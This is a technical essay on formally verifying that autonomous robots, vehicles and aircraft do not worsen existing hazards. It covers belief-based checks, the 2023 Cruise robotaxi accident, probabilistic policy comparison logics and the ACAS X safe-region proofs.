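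Once the robot has recognised a hazard, both formulas fail for the same reason that G ¬bad does. If a gas level of 2 counts as bad and the sensor reports it correctly, the robot believes that something bad is happening before it has chosen an action, so both formulas are false whatever it does next. The developers could make G ¬B bad pass by disconnecting the sensor.

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives another formula, under which the agent never intends to achieve anything it believes will eventually lead to a bad situation. This works well for an agent that starts in a safe situation. But "eventually" normally includes the present, so if the situation is already bad, every course of action counts as leading to a bad situation, and the formula rules out every intention. Even if "eventually" covered only the future, the robot could not intend to back out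 of the doorway, because the gas would still be at level 2 afterwards. It could satisfy the formula by forming no intention and staying where it is, with the worker trapped behind it.

The satellite raised a similar problem. Fisher and colleagues could not prove that the satellite always believes it is on its path, because a fault might push it off. They suggest showing that it eventually recognises when it has left the path and then intends to return as soon as possible. AJPF can check the intention, but recognition depends on the sensors. Attempts to verify such properties revealed several bugs, including one that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. The requirement is sensible for recovery, but it does not forbid a recovery that makes matters worse.

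### The belief version of non-worsening

A better requirement is that if the agent believes a hazard is present, and believes that an action would worsen it, the agent does not take that action. For a hazard h and an action a, this is:

G ((B present(h) ∧ B worsens(a, h)) → ¬does(a))

The doorway has two hazards and four actions, so the full requirement combines eight such formulas. "Worsens" must still be defined relative to a baseline, which here is holding. The formulas must also use the robot's beliefs at the time it chose, since a later reading could change them.

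Suppose the robot believes that the gas is at level 2, that driving past could strike a spark, and that the valve is sound. The requirement forbids it to drive past but allows it to hold, back out or close the valve. The robot no longer fails the requirement by recognising the leak. But if the valve is in fact corroded, the robot can close it and start a fire without violating the requirement.

The same is true if the robot has no information about the valve, because it then has no belief that closing it would make the leak worse. A stricter version requires a positive belief that the action is safe:

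G ((B present(h) ∧ does(a)) → B harmless(a, h))

Here "harmless" means the action does not worsen h. A robot that knows about the leak but not the valve would then have to leave the valve alone. Dennis and colleagues verified a similar property for a cruise-control agent, which accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

A robot can also pass the first version because its developers never wrote a rule that creates the belief "worsens". To rule this out, engineers can use AJPF to check that the robot never has this belief when a hazard is present. That check should fail, and the counterexample will show a situation in which the requirement restricts the robot.

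### How strong is the case for checking beliefs?

The argument for this approach is that an agent's decisions are finite and a computer can check them all without a model of the outside world. Fisher and colleagues add that we judge people in much the same way. If a competent person considers all the available information and chooses what seems safest, we usually regard that as safe behaviour even if it turns out badly. They also want to distinguish a system that causes danger by mistake from one that does so knowingly.

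The number of decisions is finite if the agent works with simple facts instead of exact measurements, but state-space explosion can still make it too large to check. The satellite check grew from 33 states to 16,609 when the agent could perceive thruster faults, though the property being checked also differed slightly. The running times date from about 2013, so they are a poor guide to performance on current computers. In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that proof methods do not scale well and that verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible. His solution is to keep the agent small and leave most of the complexity to other components.

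Verification with AJPF requires a system with a separate decision-maker. Fisher told Muehlhauser that such designs seemed to be becoming more common, but that his evidence was anecdotal. If a neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, there may be no explicit list of beliefs for AJPF to inspect.

The claim that a computer can check the decisions is the strongest part of the argument. AJPF runs the real program, so there is no separate model of the agent that might differ from the software in use. It found errors that simulation had missed in both the satellite and the unmanned aircraft. Engineers can also look up the agent's explicit beliefs in the program, which avoids the problem that Bellot and colleagues found with inferring an agent's expectations from its behaviour.

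The claim that no model of the world is needed is only partly true. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which perceptions to supply, and when they can change, amounts to an abstract model. In the satellite study, perceptions changed only when the agent acted. Leaving out a combination of perceptions because it seems impossible is also an assumption, though engineers can state it openly.

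Checking the 500-foot rule required a much more detailed model, and the first one overestimated the minimum separation, giving 1,129 feet where the flight simulator gave 820 feet for the same encounter. Webster and colleagues traced part of the difference to the model's instant turns, and more realistic turns reduced its figure to 929 feet. Adding detail can also make a check less general, since a model that includes only certain flight paths may never produce some of the perceptions that a random generator would.

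Non-worsening also depends on a model of the world inside the robot. To believe that closing a corroded valve would start a fire, the robot must contain some rule about valves and fires. AJPF can check that the robot acts on its belief, but not that the rule is true. Someone still has to check this model, even though it is now in the robot rather than on the verifier's computer.

### The Cruise accident

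On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. He recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Parts of the Exponent report are heavily redacted. The table gives times in seconds before or after the taxi hit the pedestrian.

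| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The taxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The taxi's predictions for the pedestrian and the other car are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one. |
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The taxi loses track of her, though it still detects her intermittently. |
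| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The three senses of "known" help to distinguish the failures. At −4.8 seconds the software was tracking both the pedestrian and the other car, but it was not assessing the risk that they would collide. By the time the taxi stopped, the hazard was a person trapped under it, which the software did not register because it had recorded a side impact instead.

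Cruise says this classification caused the taxi to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over is meant to reduce risk by getting a vehicle out of traffic, and may well be the right response after a minor side collision.

### How a proof could hold while the hazard got worse

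Cruise's software may not have been an agent of the kind AJPF checks, but suppose an engineer wrote its decision after a collision as two plans. If the agent believes that the impact was from the side and that it is not in the outermost lane, it pulls over. Otherwise, it stays where it is. The engineer then verifies that the agent never moves if it believes that a person is underneath and that moving would make things worse.

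This property could well hold for every combination of perceptions, including the one from the accident, a side impact with nobody detected underneath. The agent would pull over, and the property would hold because the agent would not believe that anyone was underneath. Checking more combinations would not help, because the check would already have covered this one.

The stricter version, under which the agent moves only if it believes that moving is harmless, could also pass. The agent would believe this if its rules treated pulling over as safe after a side impact. The stricter version makes the agent cautious when it lacks a belief, but doesn't help when it holds a false one.

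Comparing what actually happens gives the opposite result. The pedestrian was already in serious danger when the taxi stopped, and much of her injury would have occurred even if it had stayed there. But the injuries from the dragging were induced harm relative to a baseline in which the taxi stayed still.

In Fisher and colleagues' terms, the agent would be "innocent" because it did not knowingly choose a dangerous option. But when they compare the agent with a human, they also require the decision-maker to take all the available information into account. According to Koopman, the pedestrian's lower legs and feet were visible to a side camera throughout the event. The system briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. It also had a recent record of a pedestrian a few feet away. We would not call a person careful if they ignored evidence like this,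 so proving that the agent acts well on its beliefs does not prove that it meets the standard we apply to people.

### Guaranteeing what the system perceives

Fisher and colleagues recognise this limit, and treat the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a separate analysis from the choices it makes. To get from a proof about beliefs to a conclusion about the world, engineers need two further guarantees:

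- **No missed hazards:** if a hazard is present when the system chooses, the system believes that it is present.
- **No missed effects:** if an action would worsen that hazard, the system believes that it would.

If a hazard is present and an action would worsen it, these guarantees ensure that the system believes both facts. The belief version of non-worsening then ensures that it does not take the action. The system therefore never worsens a hazard covered by the guarantees. In the Cruise accident, the guarantee against missed hazards failed, so the agent's good decisions did not ensure that it would avoid worsening the hazard.

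Dennis and colleagues, for example, used AJPF to show that a rescue robot either believes it has seen a person or visits every square of a three-by-three grid. To conclude that the robot finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. They state these assumptions explicitly, so anyone using the result can see what it depends on.

The assumption about the sensors is that the robot believes it sees a person if and only if one is there. Non-worsening requires only that the robot believes it sees a person whenever one is there, because a false alarm cannot make it overlook a real hazard. But false alarms can still be harmful. For example, if the robot wrongly believes that every way out of the doorway would cause a fire, it will stay there and keep the exit blocked.

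It is also very hard to guarantee that the system misses no hazards. No camera detects every person in every position, and a person lying close to a vehicle may be in a blind spot. Koopman reports that the taxi's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A realistic guarantee would therefore state how often the system may miss a hazard and under what conditions. Dennis and colleagues hoped to extend their method to such guarantees, for instance by assuming that sensor data are correct 98% of the time.

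Engineers can also control when the system deletes a belief. For the unmanned aircraft's fuel level, deletion was a safety requirement because a newer reading replaces the old one. But losing sight of a pedestrian is not evidence that she has gone, so a suitable property would be that once the agent believes a person is nearby, it keeps that belief until it has evidence that the person has left. AJPF can check this property. If the taxi's software had satisfied it, the software would still have had a pedestrian to account for when the taxi stopped.

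### Caution when the type of hazard is uncertain

When a system can't tell what kind of hazard it faces, it can consider every kind that fits the evidence. The requirement is then that it takes an action only if doing so would not worsen any hazard it can't rule out. After the taxi stopped, the possibilities would have included a side collision with nobody underneath and a person trapped under the vehicle. Pulling over might be fine in the first case but terrible in the second, so the requirement forbids it.

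| Requirement | Pulling over after the collision |
|---|---|
| Do not take an action believed to worsen a hazard. | passes |
| Act only if the action is believed to be harmless. | passes, if the rules treat pulling over as safe after a side impact |
| Act only if the action is harmless in every situation not ruled out. | fails, if a trapped person is still a possibility |
| Do not worsen any hazard that is present. | fails |

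The difficult part is deciding what evidence is enough to rule out a hazard. If the system removes the trapped person from the list after a single classification of the crash as a side impact, this requirement is no better than the others. The system should need positive evidence of where the pedestrian is before it rules out that someone is trapped. Koopman argues that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the vehicle, should be unambiguous before the vehicle moves.

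The taxi used a form of this caution before the impact. It braked because something was in the space ahead, and its software treated an unidentified object as a possible person. It did not do this after the impact. It also did not recognise the pedestrian when her body made a wheel spin, but the wheel slip put the vehicle into a degraded mode, which brought it to a stop. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The vehicle could therefore respond usefully to a sign of a problem without identifying the cause.

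Waiting can give the system time to learn more. Remote operators connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision, even if this holds up traffic.

Cruise made a similar change to the vehicle's behaviour in November 2023, when it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator, the fault could make a vehicle try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, for example if a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Cruise stated that with the update, the vehicle would have remained stationary on 2 October. NHTSA repeats this statement but does not report a test of it.

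The recall concerned what the vehicle does after a collision, so it would not by itself correct the failure to anticipate the first collision or the loss of tracking. Ordinary driving also gives little evidence about how well such a change works, because only five of the 1,113 reports of pedestrian conflicts that Cruise identified for NHTSA involved a collision with a pedestrian.

Staying still can be more dangerous than moving, as with the robot in the doorway. If a vehicle has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire, a trapped person may be in more danger if it stays than if it moves a short distance. If the vehicle can rule out neither a person underneath nor a fire, moving might worsen the first hazard and staying might worsen the second. The cautious requirement then forbids both moving and staying, and a sensible choice depends on how likely each possibility is and how severe the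 harm would be.

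## Comparing probabilities of harm

When every action might make some hazard worse, engineers can require that the system's choice not make harm more likely overall. They compare two policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes which action the system takes in each situation. The requirement is:

P(F harm, chosen policy) ≤ P(F harm, baseline policy) + ε

"Eventually p", written F p, is true of a run if p holds in at least one of its states. Both probabilities are for runs that start from the same state. The tolerance ε, which can be zero, is the largest increase that the engineers will accept. The requirement does not distinguish between degrees of harm, so if severity matters, the engineers need a separate inequality for each degree, such as one for any injury and another for death.

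### Computing each side

The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities. Once a policy fixes the actions, only chance remains. A probabilistic model checker then finds x(s), the probability of eventually reaching harm from state s. It sets x(s) to 1 in states where harm has occurred and to 0 in states from which harm is impossible. For every other state it solves

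x(s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where a is the action that the policy takes in s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

In the doorway example, x is 0.04 in state (1,0) and 0.50 in (3,0), so the equation gives the same risk as before for closing the valve, 0.086. With holding (0.10) as the baseline, closing the valve passes even with a tolerance of zero, while driving past (0.16) passes only if the tolerance is at least 0.06.

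These calculations are feasible for much larger models. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) studies a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. The largest model had about 116 million states. The model checker PRISM took 488 seconds to build it and between 5 and 14 minutes to check each property, whereas simulating 10,000 runs took more than two weeks. The probability of an emergency landing was between 0.0552 and 0.0628. It is a range because the model allows each action's duration to be rounded up or down.

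Hoffmann and colleagues point out that engineers can easily substitute a different decision rule and repeat the analysis. That would give both probabilities of harm in the requirement, but someone would still have to compare them.

### Why one bound cannot compare two policies

The standard logic for such models is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Its formulas compare a probability with a fixed number, as in P≤0.10 [F injury]. In a Markov decision process, this formula holds only if the probability of injury is at most 0.10 under every policy. It fails in the doorway because driving past exceeds that limit, which has no bearing on whether closing the valve is better than holding.

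Engineers can work around this by computing the baseline risk first, restricting the model to closing the valve, and then checking the bound of 0.10. This works for one baseline and one starting state, but every starting state needs its own bound. If holding carries a risk of 0.02 in another room, for example, a bound of 0.10 is far too lenient there.

PCTL checks each probability bound against all policies separately, so putting two bounds in one formula doesn't help compare policies. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the probability is below 0.5 or above 0.5". In PCTL, this requires either that every policy gives a probability below 0.5 or that every policy gives one above 0.5. It fails if one policy gives 0.3 and another gives 0.7, although each policy on its own satisfies the description. A formula that compares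 policies needs variables that stand for them.

### An average that hides an increase

Closing the valve passes the overall comparison, but it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.50 if the valve is corroded. The table shows the expected number of injuries in 1,000 such doorways, each with one worker.

| Valve | Doorways | Injuries if the robots hold | Injuries if the robots close the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
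| Sound | 900 | 90 | 36 |
| Corroded | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 86 |

Closing the valves prevents a net 14 injuries, but there are five times as many injuries beside the corroded ones. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on whether the robot could find out which valves are corroded. If nobody can tell, every worker faces the same risk as far as anyone knows, and the overall comparison is reasonable.

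If the robot can inspect the valve safely, the requirement should apply separately to sound and corroded valves, so that closing a corroded valve fails the requirement. A robot that closes sound valves and backs out when it finds a corroded one has a risk of 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.042, less than half the risk of closing every valve. Under the overall requirement, developers have no reason to add the inspection, because closing the valve without inspecting it already passes.

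### How much of the harm is induced

The overall probabilities also don't determine how much of the harm is induced, meaning that it would not have occurred in the baseline. There are 100 injuries when the robots hold and 86 when they close the valves. If all 86 injured workers are among the 100 who would have been injured anyway, closing the valves induces no injuries. If none of them are, it induces 86. The probability of induced injury could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.086.

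In general, if the risk is p under the chosen policy and b under the baseline, then

max(0, p − b) ≤ induced harm ≤ min(p, 1 − b).

The lower limit applies when the two groups of injured people overlap as much as possible, and the upper limit when they overlap as little as possible.

Considering the two kinds of valve separately narrows the range:

- **Sound valves:** p = 0.04 and b = 0.10, so the probability of induced injury is between 0 and 0.04. Multiplying by 0.9, the proportion of sound valves, gives 0 to 0.036.
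- **Corroded valves:** p = 0.50 and b = 0.10, so it is between 0.40 and 0.50. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.04 to 0.05.

Adding these gives a range of 0.04 to 0.086, so closing the valves causes at least 40 injuries per 1,000 doorways, which the totals alone did not show.

A range may be enough to decide whether an action is acceptable. If the site's rules limit the probability of induced injury to 0.01, closing the valve fails because even the lowest possible value is 0.04. If the limit is 0.09, closing the valve passes. If the limit is 0.05, engineers need more information.

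### What a causal model would add

To get a single number, engineers need to know what would happen to the same worker, in the same circumstances, under each action. They cannot work this out from the probabilities, and two invented mechanisms show why.

In the first mechanism, injury depends on how badly the gas has already affected the worker. The weakest workers are injured whatever the robot does, and a more dangerous action also injures some stronger ones. The groups injured by each action therefore overlap as much as possible, and the probability of induced injury is 0.04. In the second mechanism, injury depends on where the worker is standing. Holding injures workers deep inside the room, who cannot get out in time, while closing the valve injures workers beside the pipe. No worker is in both places, so every injury from closing the valve is induced, and the probability of induced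 injury is 0.086. Both mechanisms are consistent with every figure in the table.

A causal model would specify which mechanism is at work, or how often each applies. More detailed data can help even without such a model. If engineers knew the risks for each position in the room, they could calculate the range for each and add the results, as with the two kinds of valve. The resulting range is never wider than the original.

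Physical knowledge can sometimes show whether an action induces injury. Backing out has a risk of 0.06, so the general formula allows a probability of induced injury of up to 0.06 compared with holding. But if a clear exit never makes a worker's situation worse, anyone injured after the robot backs out would also have been injured if it had held its position, so the probability of induced injury is zero.

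### Logics with variables for policies

Ábrahám and colleagues extended the logic HyperPCTL so that its formulas can compare policies, which this literature calls schedulers. A formula first introduces one or more policies, with "for every" or "there is", and then their starting states. Each starting state begins a separate experiment, and the formula can add, subtract, multiply and compare the resulting probabilities.

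Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, independently developed a similar logic called PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic). It introduces policies and then runs that can occur under them. One of their examples concerns a system that can replace a precise sensor with one that uses less power. The formula requires that doing so reduces the probability of reaching the goal by at most ε. With harm in place of the goal, and the order of subtraction reversed, the same pattern expresses non-worsening:

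∀σ₁ ∀σ₂: (∀π₁:σ₁ ∀π₂:σ₂: X close₁ ∧ X hold₂) → P(F injury₁) − P(F injury₂) ≤ ε

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are policies, and π₁ and π₂ are runs under them. The part in brackets selects one policy that begins by closing the valve and one that begins by holding. The difference in risk is 0.086 − 0.10 = −0.014, so the formula holds even if ε is zero. For a longer task, the brackets would contain the rules that the two policies follow throughout.

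These formulas can also include both experiments in one probability, such as P(F (injury₁ ∧ unhurt₂)). Both logics calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the two experiments, which treats them as independent and gives 0.086 × 0.90 = 0.0774. Neither mechanism described above gives this figure for induced harm, because in both of them the same worker's circumstances affect both outcomes. To calculate induced harm correctly, engineers have to build one model in which both copies share those circumstances.

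### What no algorithm can decide

Both teams proved that checking these logics is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and formula. Policies can use unlimited memory and random choices, so there are infinitely many of them. Both proofs show that a general algorithm would solve a problem about probabilistic automata that researchers already knew to be undecidable.

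The problem becomes decidable for memoryless deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A finite model has finitely many of these, so a computer could in principle try them all. But with four actions in each of 20 states, there are 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion. Ábrahám and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for formulas that ask whether one suitable policy exists, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

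Their prototype was slow even on small models. Checking whether a program's running time could reveal an encryption key took 6 seconds for a model with 24 states but 43 minutes for one with 112. Searching for a way to simulate a six-sided die with a fair coin took over 16 hours on a model with only 20 states. The researchers note that the prototype could be optimised in many ways.

The restriction also excludes some sensible policies, such as trying the valve twice and then backing out, because the robot must remember how many times it has tried. Engineers can add a counter to the state, but this enlarges the model.

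Dimitrova and colleagues instead allow policies with memory and accept that some checks will be inconclusive. Their method replaces the separate policies with a combined policy that can see both experiments. The combined policy can do everything that separate policies can, so if it cannot violate the requirement, the requirement holds. If it can, the result is inconclusive, because separate policies might not be able to. A second method searches for genuine counterexamples among policies with limited memory.

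If both policies are completely specified and have finite memory, a model checker can compute the probability of harm under each and subtract one from the other, so undecidability is not an obstacle in this case. The comparison becomes difficult when the model leaves something open, such as how people will behave.

### A faster check

Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, developed an algorithm for a narrower class of formulas. These compare weighted sums of the probabilities of reaching given sets of states. Non-worsening is a simple case:

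∀σ₁ ∀σ₂: P(F injury from s₁ under σ₁) − P(F injury from s₂ under σ₂) ≤ ε

The engineers build the chosen policy into the part of the model that starts at s₁ and the baseline into the part that starts at s₂. The variables σ₁ and σ₂ then control only the choices that the model does not already fix.

Suppose the system chooses to back out, the baseline action is to hold, and the model does not specify whether the worker walks to the exit or stays where she is.

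| Worker's behaviour | Risk if the robot holds | Risk if the robot backs out |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the exit | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Stays where she is | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If the two behaviours are equally likely, the average risks are 0.10 and 0.06, as before. The algorithm looks for a violation in four steps:

1. It groups the probabilities that share a policy and a starting state. Here each is in its own group.
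2. It extends the model to record which target states a run has reached, and assigns a reward the first time the run reaches each one. The reward for an injury is +1 after backing out and −1 after holding, matching the signs in the formula.
3. It computes the largest expected reward for each group. These are 0.08, when the worker walks after the robot backs out, and −0.07, when she stays while it holds.
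4. It adds the results. The total is 0.01, so the requirement fails if ε is zero.

This is a false alarm, since backing out is safer whether the worker walks or stays. The algorithm compared a worker who walks with one who stays, the mistake that the "same events" condition prevents in non-probabilistic formulas.

Using one variable for both policies would not prevent the false alarm. Gerlach and colleagues prove that a policy with memory can act differently depending on where the run started, so a single policy allows the same choices as two separate ones. Engineers can avoid the false alarm by checking each behaviour separately or by assigning probabilities to them.

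The running time grows exponentially only with the number of probabilities in the formula. For any fixed number, such as the two in non-worsening, it is polynomial in the size of the model. In the general case, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Restricting policies to memoryless deterministic ones can make the problem harder. Deciding whether two probabilities can be exactly equal takes polynomial time with general policies but is NP-complete under this restriction.

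The researchers compared their tool with HyperProb and HyperPAYNT, which are both tools for HyperPCTL. They ran the comparison on a laptop, with a time limit of one hour. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | States | 2025 algorithm | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing attack | 423 | under 1 s | 3,055 s | under 1 s |
| Timing attack | 13,039 | under 1 s | out of memory | 21 s |
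| Timing attack | 1,425,379 | 490 s | out of memory | over 1 h |
| Biased coin | 249,503 | 1,358 s | out of memory | over 1 h |
| Robot and janitor | 994,803 | 6 s | not supported | over 1 h |
| Robot and janitor | 7,979,603 | 48 s | not supported | over 1 h |

In the last test, a robot crosses a grid while a janitor moves around and may block its way. The property being checked is that the janitor's behaviour makes almost no difference to the robot's chance of reaching its target. It holds if the janitor starts on the target and fails if he starts in the next cell, from which he can always stop the robot. The tool ran out of memory at 27 million states. Loops also slow the calculation, as with the biased coin, which has fewer states but many loops.

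The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other tools, which handle far more general formulas, and none of the tests concerns an existing hazard. But non-worsening has an especially simple form within this class, so the results are good reason to think that engineers could check it on models with millions of states.

*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) extended the algorithm to events that recur infinitely often and to several comparisons at once. Making several comparisons at once is useful when more than one person is at risk. For example, engineers could check whether there is a single policy under which neither of two workers faces a higher risk than in the baseline.

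Deciding whether one policy can make several targets equally likely is PSPACE-hard, but the problem takes polynomial time to solve if each target may have its own policy. The researchers report that their implementation is orders of magnitude faster than general tools on the benchmarks it can handle.

These methods are reportedly efficient largely because they can compute each probability separately on the original model once the policies are fixed. This also limits their use for studying harm, because induced harm depends on how the outcomes of two actions coincide, and separate probabilities do not contain this information.

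### Causing harm by making it more likely

On one common account of causation, an action causes an outcome if it makes the outcome more probable. Dimitrova and colleagues express this in PHL, using the example of a car that enters the opposite lane when another vehicle is approaching. Their formula holds if there are two policies that differ only in this action and an accident is more likely under the policy that includes it.

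Non-worsening with zero tolerance is nearly the reverse of the causal formula, because it requires the chosen policy not to raise the probability of harm above the baseline. But the quantifiers differ, since the causal formula is true if the action raises the probability for even one pair of policies. Entering the opposite lane might usually reduce the risk of an accident, for example by avoiding a stopped lorry, and still count as a cause because it is dangerous in some other situation.

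The conclusion also depends on how specifically the engineers describe the situation. Closing the valve causes injury by this definition if they consider only corroded valves, but not if they consider all valves together, because the overall risk falls from 0.10 to 0.086. The more specific description is usually better for explaining an accident, since by then an investigator can examine the valve.

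Showing that an action raises the probability of injury does not prove that it caused a particular injury. If a worker is injured after the robot closes a corroded valve, the probability that she would have escaped injury had the robot not closed it is at least 0.40/0.50, or 80%. If she is injured after the robot closes a sound valve, that probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. An action that lowers the overall risk can therefore still cause an individual injury.

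### When the probabilities are estimates

A model checker's results are only as reliable as the probabilities in the model, which usually come from limited data. If the proportion of corroded valves is c, the risk of closing the valve is 0.04 + 0.46c. This is below 0.10 only if c is less than about 13%, which is uncomfortably close to the example's value of 10%.

Suppose the figure for c comes from an inspection of 50 valves, 5 of which were corroded. A 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 3% to 22%, which puts the risk of closing the valve between about 0.05 and 0.14. The engineers cannot tell whether closing the valve is better than holding. If they had inspected 600 valves and found 60 corroded, the upper end of the interval would be just below 13% and closing the valve would pass, assuming the other figures are correct.

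When the risks of the chosen policy and the baseline depend on the same unknown, it is better to compare the two policies at each value of that unknown. Comparing the highest possible risk of the chosen policy with the lowest possible risk of the baseline can be far too strict. For example, if nobody knows how flammable the gas is, the risk of holding might be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 and the risk of backing out from 0.03 to 0.09. These ranges overlap, yet backing out may be 40% less risky at every level of flammability. Likewise, comparing two decision rules for the drone's emergency landings requires the same rounding for both.

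The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate. Suppose the figures for the robot in the quiet warehouse, 0.0002 and 0.0004, are probabilities of injury per trip. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need nearly 120,000 trips under each policy. A model checker can compute such small probabilities even if no injury has occurred, but it requires the probabilities of the events that lead to an injury, and those events may be just as rare.

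A fixed tolerance can also be much too large for rare events. With ε = 0.001, the warehouse robot could raise the risk from 0.0002 to 0.0012, a sixfold increase, and still pass. A proportional tolerance, such as 5% of the baseline risk, avoids this problem but requires more precise estimates.

### Tolerances that add up

Small tolerances can permit a large increase in risk if the system makes many decisions. Suppose a robot makes n decisions, and engineers check that, in every state the robot could reach, taking its chosen action once and then following the baseline adds at most ε to the risk. Over all n decisions, the risk can still rise by as much as nε.

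Let Rₖ be the risk if the robot follows its own policy for the first k decisions and the baseline after that. R₀ is then the baseline risk and Rₙ is the risk of the robot's own policy. Going from Rₖ₋₁ to Rₖ changes only one decision, so it adds at most ε. After n such changes,

Rₙ ≤ R₀ + nε.

With ε = 0.001 and 100 decisions, the risk could rise by up to 0.10. In the doorway, this would double the risk of holding. Proportional tolerances compound instead of adding, so a 1% increase per decision could multiply the risk by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7.

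If the tolerance on each decision, ε, is zero, the robot's policy is no riskier than the baseline, however many decisions it makes. This is a strong reason to allow no tolerance on individual decisions. If some tolerance is unavoidable, engineers can set one limit for the whole task and either compare complete policies or divide the limit among the decisions.

The number of robots matters too. If 10,000 robots each make 100 decisions a day, a tolerance of one in a million per decision allows an average of one additional injury every day.

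## Proofs about moving aircraft and robots

Theorem provers can handle the continuous motion of aircraft and robots if engineers describe the software's decisions and the physical motion in one logic. Researchers used such a logic to examine a collision-avoidance system for airliners at more than 600 billion points. They found cases where its advice could create a conflict between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

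### A logic for software and motion

Differential dynamic logic states safety requirements in the form

p → [α]q,

which means that if p holds at the start, then q holds after every run of the program α. Besides ordinary instructions, the program can contain differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed change over time. A run may follow these equations for any length of time, so "after every run" covers every moment of the motion, not only the end. The related formula p → ⟨α⟩q means that q holds after at least one run.

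The program can also leave some behavior and values unspecified. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lets obstacles move in any way up to a maximum speed and uses symbols instead of numbers for quantities such as braking power, so one proof covers a whole family of robots.

As a simple example, suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, moving towards it at speed v and braking at rate b. Writing d′ and v′ for the rates of change of distance and speed, the motion is

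d′ = −v, v′ = −b.

To prove that the robot stops in time, we can look for an invariant, a property that stays true throughout the motion if it is true at the start. Let M = 2bd − v². Then

M′ = 2bd′ − 2vv′ = −2bv + 2bv = 0.

M never changes, so if it is positive at the start, it stays positive. Since v² can't be negative, a positive M means d is positive and the robot has not reached the wall. The robot therefore stops in time if d > v²/(2b), the usual braking distance. At 2 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², it must start braking more than 2 metres from the wall.

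This proof does not require calculating the robot's path, which is useful because many differential equations have no simple solution. The theorem prover KeYmaera and its successor, KeYmaera X, apply the same method to much larger systems. They break a program into parts and reduce the proof to statements about arithmetic. If the program makes decisions repeatedly, the proof also needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after each round of deciding and moving.

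### Safe regions for ACAS X

TCAS chooses its advice using hand-written rules, while its successor, ACAS X, uses a large table of numbers. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), developers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each advisory, since unnecessary advice disturbs pilots. A computer works backwards from the time of the possible collision to find the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation. In flight, ACAS X chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

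The table has no written rules for engineers to inspect. No system can prevent every near collision either, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid one. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore works out where each advisory is guaranteed to be safe and compares the results with the table. It does this in three steps.

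**Derive the safe regions.** Suppose an aircraft with ACAS X is flying level and receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so g/4 is about 8 ft/s². At g/4, the aircraft reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. From then on, its height above the starting altitude after t seconds is at least

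25t − 39 feet.

If the other aircraft, called the intruder, is flying level at the same starting altitude, the vertical separation exceeds 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the aircraft take longer than this to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If they are closing at 800 feet per second, they must start at least about 5,000 feet apart. A pilot who climbs faster than required only increases the separation.

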